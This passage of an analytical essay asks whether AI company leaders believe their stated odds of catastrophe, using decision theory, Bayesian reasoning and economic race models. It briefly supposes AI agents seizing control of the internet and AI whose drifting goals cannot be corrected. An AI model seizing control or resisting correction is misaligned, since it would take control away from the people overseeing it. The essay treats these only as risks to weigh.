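# Inferring AI executives' real risk beliefs from their conduct

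## What AI company leaders say the odds are, and what their conduct might add

Several leaders of the top AI companies have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (also called xAI) makes Grok, has said 10% to 20%. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have warned of the danger without settling on a figure. All four are still building more powerful systems. The Axios report *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (September 2026) described the companies as going "full speed ahead" even while they pleaded for regulation or a global pause.

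AI researchers call such a number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Below, "stated odds" means the p(doom) a leader has given in public.

People in the field have long discussed why company leaders keep building AI despite the odds of catastrophe they give. The question reached a much wider public that same month, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views and compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. One might expect someone who believed that to stop making aircraft. Either the AI leaders do not believe their own figures, or they have other reasons for continuing. How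 they spend their companies' money, when they launch products and which laws they support are all evidence of what they believe, though a single choice usually fits more than one combination of belief and motive.

### The figures on record

Amodei has been giving numbers for years. Fortune (2023) quotes him in July of that year guessing that things would go really well, with a smaller chance that they would not. When asked for his p(doom) at an Axios event in Washington, he gave a 25% chance that things go really, really badly and a 75% chance of a very good outcome, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. The Washington Times (2026) dates the remark to September 2025. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could* reports that he declined to name a figure on CNN a year later.

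Musk gave his range at an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, while he was raising billions for his own AI company (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The Economist asked him about it again in July 2026. According to a website's summary of that interview, he stood by 10–20%, but in the machine transcript on the same page, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he says only that the risk is "not zero" and, when pressed on the number, talks about the heat death of the universe. Senator Ted Cruz says Musk told him 10% to 20% (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026). The newest figure comes from the Russian outlet Life.ru, whose article *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* cites an interview with China Media Group. That figure deserves little weight until a recording or a more reliable outlet confirms it.

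The main evidence for Hassabis is his signature on a statement published in spring 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It urged the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), an article on the movement behind such warnings, names Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among the hundreds who signed, but does not name Musk. The statement gives no probability, so a person could have signed it in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

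| Leader | Date | Stated odds | Event, as worded | Time horizon in the remark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | none | Fortune |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | TechRadar |
| Amodei | September 2026 | refuses a single number | "something going wrong" | none | International Business Times |
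| Musk | October 2024 | 10–20% | "it goes bad" | none | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Musk | July 2026 | "not zero" | risk from AI and robots | ten years, in the interviewer's question only | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| Musk | late September 2026 | about 10% | a negative scenario | none | Life.ru |
| Altman | September 2026 | none | handling the risks "could go very wrong" | none | The Washington Times |
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | spring 2023 | none | extinction from AI | none | *The AI doomers are getting doomier* |

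Apart from Musk's, the more recent statements describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, was cautious about putting an exact percentage on humanity's downfall (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies such share sales, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, so the phrase is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. On 25 November 2026, Amodei defended himself on X against the charge of wanting to hand human free will to machines. According to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain* (2026), he conceded that AI's ability to improve itself may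 need limits, but gave no odds.

### What the numbers leave open

It is hard to say what evidence would make any of these people admit that their number was wrong, partly because "doom" has no agreed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use it to mean literal extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Journalists writing about the same sentence interpreted Amodei's 25% differently. TechRadar took it as a society-ending disaster, Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job* put job losses and security risks in its headline, and The Washington Times listed loss of control, job disruption and misuse together. Amodei could consistently hold 25% for all those outcomes together and 2% for extinction.

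The outcome Musk gives odds for has been described in more extreme terms over time. In Riyadh he said that "it goes bad". In July 2026 The Economist's interviewer reminded him of a 10–20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, and he did not correct the description.

The missing time horizon matters because the annual risk depends on it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has given a 10–20% chance of the end of humanity within thirty years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said more than 10% within ten. Hubinger's estimate implies a higher annual risk. Spread evenly over the years, 10% in a decade is about 1.05% a year, while 20% over thirty years, the top of Hinton's range, is about 0.74%. Amodei's 25% and Musk's 10–20% have no period attached, so they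 can't be converted to annual risks.

Then there is the question of what the number assumes about everyone's behaviour. Amodei raised this himself on CNN. A fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", he said, when the risk is very low if the industry and governments take the right path and possibly higher than the quoted figures if they take the wrong one. A single number then has to be an average over the two paths:

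overall risk = (chance of the wrong path × risk on it) + (chance of the right path × risk on it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right path carries a 2% risk. If the wrong path carries a 40% risk, Amodei's overall 25% means he thinks the world has about a 61% chance of taking the wrong path. If the wrong path carries a 90% risk, the same 25% means he thinks that chance is about 26%. These two beliefs would give him different reasons to stop or continue. It is also unclear whether the 25% already accounts for Anthropic's own safety work. If it does, he may think the odds would be worse without his company. If it does not, he may think they will turn out better than he said.

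Finally, these estimates have little evidence behind them. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", presumably including himself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. That is a fair criticism of the figure's accuracy, but it leaves open whether executives believe what they say, since people hold many firm beliefs on gut feeling. The lack of data does make it more likely that the figure changes with the questioner and the mood. No outcome could show whether the figure was right, because someone who puts the risk at 25% and someone who puts it at 1% both mostly expect the world to survive.

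Leaders occasionally make claims that are easier to check. In September 2026 Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months, as The New Indian Express reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running*. The warning gives a timeframe, but because it is about what agents could do, he could still defend it if they never do it.

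### What the leaders control

If the leaders' words are this loose, their decisions may be more informative. A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. There are few such companies, largely because compute is expensive. Compute is the computing power, in practice specialised chips in large data centres, used to train a model and then run it for customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with Musk's company, SpaceXAI. The SpaceXAI commitment runs into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place. Six months at that rate is $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's whole revenue for the first half of 2026 ($16.3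 billion). Musk's company is therefore renting computing power to Amodei's, and both men have given double-digit odds that the technology ends badly.

Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the compute that produced it, so a leader who fears misuse has a reason to guard them closely.

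A frontier safety framework is a policy that a company publishes, and can later rewrite, on which model capabilities require which safeguards. It is meant to settle the response before the company is under pressure to launch. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) describes it as a commitment not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without the required protections, which could have meant pausing while competitors went ahead. In February 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if competitors did not.

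### Three readings

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) listed the possibilities an ordinary reader might see: the people giving the warnings are spectacularly wrong, are exaggerating for relevance or funding, or are right. They would be sincere in the first and last cases, so finding out what the leaders believe means setting aside whether AI is dangerous and asking how the odds they state affect their own thinking.

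The executives may believe the odds they give. Someone who sees a 25% chance of disaster also sees a 75% chance of something else, and Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. In his September 2026 essay he argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast is reckless, as Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reports. Musk is more fatalistic: "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." The Economist's interviewer asked him whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. The comparison is good up to a point, but a passenger can stay on the ground, while nobody can opt out of a world in which a competitor builds the dangerous system. A person who expects competitors to continue may therefore believe the figure and still see no safety in quitting. Amodei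 was also saying 10% or 20% three years before his company had shares to sell to the public, which favours sincerity.

Executives may also warn of catastrophe for effect. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products by claiming they're so good that they're bad. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* adds that a call to slow down is convenient for companies struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough, though it grants that executives have some legitimate concern. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

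The charge that a company oversells its safety is often grouped with these, but it should be kept separate. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which also published the extinction statement, led a public letter called *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. That accusation is about how safe Anthropic is. An executive can exaggerate his company's precautions and still be entirely honest about the size of the danger, which gives him a reason to exaggerate them.

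Anthropic's share sale shows that its warnings did little to deter investors. The company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), and the shares opened 17% above the offer price even though the prospectus mentioned "existential risks". Executives could therefore give such warnings whether or not they believed them. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down is similarly ambiguous, because it depended on global peers agreeing and on some means of enforcement. Someone who believed in the risks but thought it useless to stop alone would set those conditions, and so would someone who expected them never to be met. President Trump rejected the September proposal almost at once.

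The least discussed possibility is that the leaders give honest estimates but don't act on them, much as a smoker can agree with the statistics on lung cancer and keep smoking. This is easier because people in the field don't always mean such figures as forecasts to plan around. Axios observed that a 10% p(doom) inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

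Musk looks like the best candidate. By his own account to The Economist, he long declined to take part in AI, then helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and later decided that one could be sad about the acceleration "or join the club". (The machine transcript assigns that passage to the interviewer, but it can only be Musk's.) His mood went from worry to "enjoy the ride". If his risk estimate stayed near 10–20% throughout, something else changed his conduct. But someone who sincerely believed that estimate could have changed course in the same way after losing hope that anyone could stop the technology, which Musk says is what happened to him. He also said that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance. He could make that judgement about how much risk is worth taking while fully believing his own figure.

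Amodei's case is harder to judge. In September 2026 he wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. In early November METR, an independent research organisation, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with his appeal. The estimate came less than two months after his essay, however, and much of the measured gain may predate the essay. He had also asked the whole industry to slow down, so one company's acceleration does not contradict him outright. It would count against him if Anthropic could have slowed by itself without giving up anything that he thinks makes the world safer.

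## How choices reveal beliefs, and why they rarely reveal them alone

Anyone who cites Anthropic's speed as evidence against Amodei's stated beliefs about risk is assuming that conduct reveals belief. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want or believe from what they choose rather than what they say. Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938 to study consumers. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, an economist may conclude that she prefers tea, as long as she doesn't switch when she faces the same choice again. Her purchase depends only on her tastes because she knows what she is buying. Someone building a technology that might kill everyone is uncertain about the outcome, so his choice depends on both his tastes and his beliefs.

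### From bets to probabilities

In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out how to separate what a person believes from what she wants. He started with a proposition whose truth she doesn't care about for its own sake, and a bet that gives her the better of two prizes if it is true and the worse if it is false. If she would be equally happy with the prizes swapped, she must think the proposition 50% likely. An observer can use bets of this kind to measure how much she wants different prizes, on a scale economists call utility, and then use that scale to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she values a bicycle at 10, a book at 4 and no prize at 0. If she is equally happy with the book for certain or a bet that wins her the bicycle if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, then 10 times her probability of rain equals 4, so she thinks rain is 40% likely.

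Leonard Savage, an American statistician, published the best-known version in 1954. In his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets it out, people choose among acts, and the outcome of each act depends on the state of the world. Going out without an umbrella leads to a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. The expected utility of an act *f* is

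U(f) = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(f(s))

where P(s) is the person's probability for the state and u(f(s)) is the utility of what the act brings about in it. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts meet certain consistency conditions, they determine a single set of probabilities. An observer who knew enough of her choices could work out her odds without asking her.

People often break the conditions. In an example by the French economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that even when someone's choices are consistent, the probabilities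 that fit them need not be the ones she actually believes. It argues that the best explanation of her choices is nonetheless that she does have the beliefs and desires that fit them. That is a reasonable default, but inferring beliefs from choices then requires comparing explanations, and an executive's conduct usually has several possible explanations.

### Payoffs after a catastrophe

Suppose someone can win the same prize by betting on heads or on tails. If she picks heads, she presumably thinks heads is more likely, provided the prize is worth as much to her either way. That condition fails for an AI catastrophe that kills her, because a payoff is worth nothing to someone who is dead. When a payoff's value depends on the outcome like this, economists call the utility state-dependent.

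An executive's bets can make him seem much less worried about catastrophe than he is if he expects money to be worth less to him afterwards. Say he puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and expects money to be worth a tenth as much to him if it happens. He might be offered a choice between $1,000 if the catastrophe happens and a lottery ticket that pays $1,000 with probability *q*. The bet on catastrophe is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of the prize's normal value, and the ticket is worth *q* × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.775*q*, so he is indifferent when *q* is about 3.2%. An observer who assumes that money keeps its value would conclude that he puts the risk at 3.2%, roughly an eighth of his actual estimate. If he expected the catastrophe to kill him, the bet would be worth nothing to him, and the observer would conclude that he thinks catastrophe is impossible.

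More generally, Savage's formula multiplies probability by utility, so halving a state's probability relative to the others and doubling the importance of everything that happens in it leaves every choice the same. One choice therefore fits many combinations of belief and value, and cannot reveal the belief by itself. This is called the identification problem. Savage avoided it by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state, and by having people rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in a miserable, wet walk in dry weather. The equivalent here would be an act that makes an executive rich in a world without people.

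His states are also outside the person's control, whereas AI executives have some control over whether their product causes a catastrophe. Executives who hire safety researchers are trying to lower the probability of one, so the decision depends on how much they think the researchers can achieve as well as on how large they think the danger is. An executive who hires none may think the risk is tiny, or may think it is large and that research won't help.

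One remedy is to ask people about hypothetical choices, such as which of two possible worlds they would rather live in. For executives, that means relying again on what they say.

### When building is worth the risk

In the simplest case an executive either builds or abstains. Building brings a gain B if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, and abstaining brings nothing. If *p* is his probability of catastrophe, the expected value of building is (1 − p) × B − p × L. It is positive when

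p < B / (B + L)

Suppose an executive builds AI only when he expects the gain to outweigh the loss, and let *p* be the probability he assigns to disaster. If the loss is as large as the gain, he builds at any *p* below 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, he builds only when *p* is below 1%. His decision to build therefore puts an upper bound on *p*, but the bound depends on values that an outsider can't see. The decision puts no lower bound on *p*, since someone who thinks the danger is a myth builds too.

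The formula can also be used to infer an executive's values from his stated beliefs. If Amodei believes his 25% and is acting on it, he must regard catastrophe as less than three times as bad as success is good. By the same reasoning, Musk's 10–20% requires a ratio below nine at 10% and below four at 20%. Many people would find those ratios shockingly low for human extinction. But the loss is smaller if "catastrophe" includes outcomes that people survive. The ratios also assume that the world stays safe if one executive abstains, and it may not if his rivals carry on.

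Whose gains and losses an executive weighs also matters. An executive who thinks only of himself can gain a fortune and a place in history and can lose only his own life, while one who thinks of humanity has far more to gain and to lose. Both might choose to build at the same odds of disaster.

An executive can also build later instead of building now or abstaining. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gain and the loss are equal, at 1 each, and that waiting a few years would cut the risk from 25% to 15%. Building now is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Waiting is better unless the delay wipes out more than about 24% of the benefit. An executive's risk estimate can therefore be well under the threshold for building even though, given that estimate, he is moving too fast. His pace may therefore be better evidence of his beliefs than the fact that he builds.

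### How much extinction risk economists' models accept

Economists have tried to estimate the highest risk worth taking for humanity as a whole. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, the Stanford economist Charles Jones did some rough calculations after watching AI developers and investors such as Altman acknowledge that the technology might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Those calculations grew into a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and American Economic Review: Insights published a revised version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

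In Jones's simple model, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. He calls the possible risk figures "completely made up". Continuing is the better choice until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each a year, so the current ratio is around six.

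How quickly the value of a year of life climbs from six to ten depends on risk aversion, a coefficient for how fast extra consumption loses its value to people. At a coefficient of 1 (economists' "log utility"), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the value of a year of life reaches ten. That takes 40 years, and the yearly risks add up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, well-being has a ceiling, so consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right course is to stop at once, even with log utility.

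Jones also considers a single gamble in which adopting AI either causes human extinction or makes growth permanently faster. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a similar choice, in which a benevolent planner can pick either AI that does every job better than people or a world whose economy keeps growing at 1.75% a year. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

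| Model | Risk aversion | Growth with AI | Deaths from other causes | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1.01 | 10% a year | unchanged | 35% |
| Jones | 2 | 10% a year | unchanged | 4.9% |
| Jones | 3 | 10% a year | unchanged | 1.9% |
| Jones | 2 | infinite at once | unchanged | 7.1% |
| Jones | 2 | 10% a year | halved | 29% |
| Jones | 3 | 10% a year | halved | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1 | 30% a year | unchanged | 45% |
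| Growiec and Prettner | 1.5 | 30% a year | unchanged | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 2 | 30% a year | unchanged | about 0.001% |

When risk aversion is above 1, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk of extinction, because well-being soon nears its ceiling. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are both measured in lives, so the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the benefit. Someone who expects AI to halve the death rate could put the risk of extinction at 25%, share the risk aversion that Jones considers realistic, and still favour adopting AI.

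Growiec and Prettner's baseline is the 0.28% row, which also discounts the future at 3% a year. Taken at face value, that threshold would mean that anyone who builds AI while giving double-digit odds of catastrophe is either reckless or insincere. The threshold is so low largely because the model assumes people are already very well off. It measures consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and treats life at that minimum as no better than death. The published thresholds fit a present-day level of about 47,000 times the minimum, which would put subsistence in the United States at roughly a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people are then within half a percent of the highest well-being that any amount of consumption could bring, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If present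 consumption were 100 times the minimum and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be about 6%, which is more than twenty times the baseline but still well below the odds that Amodei and Musk give.

Both models leave out things that would make a planner more cautious. Jones points out that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse. He also says it may be best to delay AI until safety work has reduced the risk.

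The same stated odds can also go with very different hopes. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into the probability that AI of this kind arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its goals start out right but can't be corrected when they later go wrong (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They then make up values that roughly reproduce the leaders' figures, and warn against attributing those values to the men. For Amodei they use 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which give about 20%. For Musk they use 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give about 15%. In their scheme, the enormous growth comes only if AI takes over and its goals stay good, which has about a 10% chance with the first set of values and 65% with the second. A person with the second set would weigh a much larger expected gain against a similar risk, so even a sincere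 p(doom) wouldn't be enough to predict what that person does.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that the heads of AI companies have exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, judging by their public appearances and the course of their lives, or that they feel competition forces them to take the risk. That may be right, but inferring low risk aversion from someone's career assumes that he saw the risk. An executive with ordinary risk aversion could have had the same career if he privately thought the danger was negligible.

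### Weighing a piece of conduct

A single choice can't settle whether an executive holds a belief, but it can make it more or less likely that they do. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the choice if they hold the belief divided by its probability if they don't. Multiplying the prior odds that they hold the belief by this ratio gives the updated odds.

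Suppose we initially think an executive is equally likely to believe the double-digit odds he states or to privately think the risk negligible. All the numbers here are invented. He calls for regulation, which he would do with probability 0.30 if he believed those odds and 0.25 if he didn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, so the probability that he believes the odds rises from 50% to 55%. If he instead did something with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, the ratio would be 10, and the probability would rise from 50% to 91%. The second act is better evidence, even though a believer is less likely to do it than the first, because a sceptic would hardly ever do it.

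If the executive doesn't take the rare step, the probability that they believe in the risk falls only to 45%, since most believers wouldn't have taken it either. Critics who point to a dramatic step that a worried executive hasn't taken often have a weaker argument than they think, unless they can show that nearly every worried executive would have taken it.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. If four acts were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they would raise a probability of 50% to about 67%. But acts often aren't independent. A company that has decided to present itself as careful may publish a safety policy, fund research and send its chief executive to testify, all for that same reason. Together, those acts should then count as little more evidence than one of them would alone.

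The fact that the leader of a frontier AI company builds AI has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of what they believe about the risks. Everyone who holds that job builds AI, whatever their beliefs, and people whose fears kept them out of the industry aren't in the sample. Choices that vary among people in the same position can reveal more.

Costs help to identify such choices. Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative if speaker and listener want the same thing, as when two drivers signal which way they will turn. Executives and the public don't always want the same thing, and warnings of catastrophe seem to have cost Anthropic little when it sold its shares. A costly signal is an act that would not be worth imitating for someone without the belief. The standard example is a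 university degree. Even if the course taught nothing useful, the degree can show an employer that a candidate is able, so long as less able people would find the course too hard to finish.

Being expensive isn't enough. Suppose a pause in development costs a company $1 billion and improves its reputation by $1.5 billion. A sceptic would pause as readily as a believer. If the reputation is worth only $0.3 billion, the sceptic loses $0.7 billion by pausing. A believer who values the reduction in risk at $2 billion still comes out ahead. The pause separates them only if its cost is greater than the reputation it earns, and smaller than the reputation and the reduction in risk put together. (These figures, too, are made up.)

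An outsider therefore has to ask who pays. If a delay costs the shareholders a billion and the chief executive a small part of his fortune, it is weaker evidence of his own beliefs than the sum suggests. When an executive does something at his own expense and expects nobody to find out, the act may be unusually good evidence, because he can't expect it to improve his reputation or signal anything to others.

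### Beliefs that do not guide action

All of this assumes that the executive has a definite belief and acts on it. Savage went further and defined belief by choice, so that thinking rain more likely than snow means preferring to stake a good prize on rain. On that definition, the smoker who accepts the statistics on lung cancer may value smoking more than the years he expects to lose, but he can't be failing to act on his belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some people are irrational about how to get what they want, and don't bet on the event they think more likely. It also describes people who say they would never risk their lives for $10, though they would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note. They know that cars kill pedestrians, but they don't think of crossing the road as a gamble.

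What people want can also influence what they believe. In motivated reasoning, people accept a conclusion they like if the evidence allows it, but accept one they dislike only if the evidence compels it. Self-deception goes further, in that people keep themselves from recognising something they have good reason to believe. Executives with a lot of money and pride invested in AI have a motive to do both, so their private estimates of the danger might fall while they keep repeating old figures in public.

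But he can make himself comfortable more easily by leaving the 25% alone and persuading himself that the odds would be worse without him. Outsiders can compare his p(doom) with other experts' estimates, but nobody can observe what would have happened without his company, so this flattering belief is hard to check. An executive who had deceived himself this way would give the same figure in private as in public and would pass any test of sincerity about the size of the danger, because his mistake would be about his own effect on it.

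Philosophers also distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, that is, using it as a premise for some practical purpose. A barrister can accept that her client is innocent for the length of the trial, whatever she privately believes. An executive can accept at a budget meeting that the company will have customers in ten years without being confident that humanity will survive that long. A safety researcher may work as though catastrophe were likely, without believing that it is, because that is when the work would matter most.

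Anthropic's ten-year spending commitment to Amazon doesn't show that Amodei is confident the world will still be there in 2036. The contract matters only if people survive, so it makes sense to plan it for that case, whether he puts the chance of extinction by then at 1% or at 25%.

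## Models of competition and what a race hides

An executive who refuses to build dangerous AI makes the world safer only if nobody builds it in his place. The previous section's threshold for building applies only if his refusal would rule out a catastrophe. If he has rivals, he has to compare the risk of building with the counterfactual risk, which is the risk of catastrophe that would remain if his company stopped and its rivals did not.

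Suppose one executive thinks the risk is 27% if he stays out, because rivals will build the technology anyway, and 25% if he takes part, because his company is more careful than they are. (These numbers are invented.) He takes part, and he sincerely believes his 25%. Another executive thinks the risk is 1% whatever he does, and he wants the profit. He takes part too. For either man, taking part is worth

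(c − p) × L + G

where c is the counterfactual risk, p is the risk if he takes part, L is how much worse a catastrophe is than a good outcome, and G is his private gain. Only the difference between the two risks matters, so an outsider who sees him build learns almost nothing about how high he thinks either of them is.

Amodei's 25% estimate therefore doesn't limit how bad he can think a catastrophe would be. If he thinks the risk without Anthropic is 27%, he can regard catastrophe as a thousand times as bad as success is good and still build. The worse he thinks it would be, the more reason he has to reduce the risk by those two percentage points.

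Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result with a model of two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: −(1 − π) × D

where π is the chance that the AI is safe, V is the prize, D is what a catastrophe costs each player, and I is the leader's investment. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. He prefers to lead whenever π × V exceeds I, however large D is. If he also thinks his own AI would be safer than his rival's, he gains an extra D × (π for himself − π for the rival) by leading, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the invented example it is 2% of D. The premium grows with D, so among people who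 trust themselves more than their rivals, those who most fear a catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Tan argues that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified their speed this way, though at most one of them can be running the safest company.

The cancellation arises partly because the model has no option in which both players wait. If one player doesn't deploy, his rival deploys at the same moment.

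### A race to cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, which shows how far competition pushes teams to cut precautions when they know the danger. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

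A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Take the case in which teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

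s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams settle on a 50% risk of disaster and five teams on 80%. The table applies the paper's formulas to other values.

| Capability range (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
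| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

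Every team in this model knows exactly how much danger it is creating, so a real company that cuts corners may still fully believe in the risk. A team that thought precautions were useless would take none, so the precautions a company takes are some evidence that it believes in the risk. But to infer from those precautions how likely the company thinks disaster is, an outsider would also need to know its enmity towards its rivals and how much speed it gains by skipping precautions.

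The model rests on strong assumptions. Every precaution slows a team down, only the winner's safety matters, and teams choose once and cannot respond to each other or agree on a limit.

### When rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, instead of choosing only once. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

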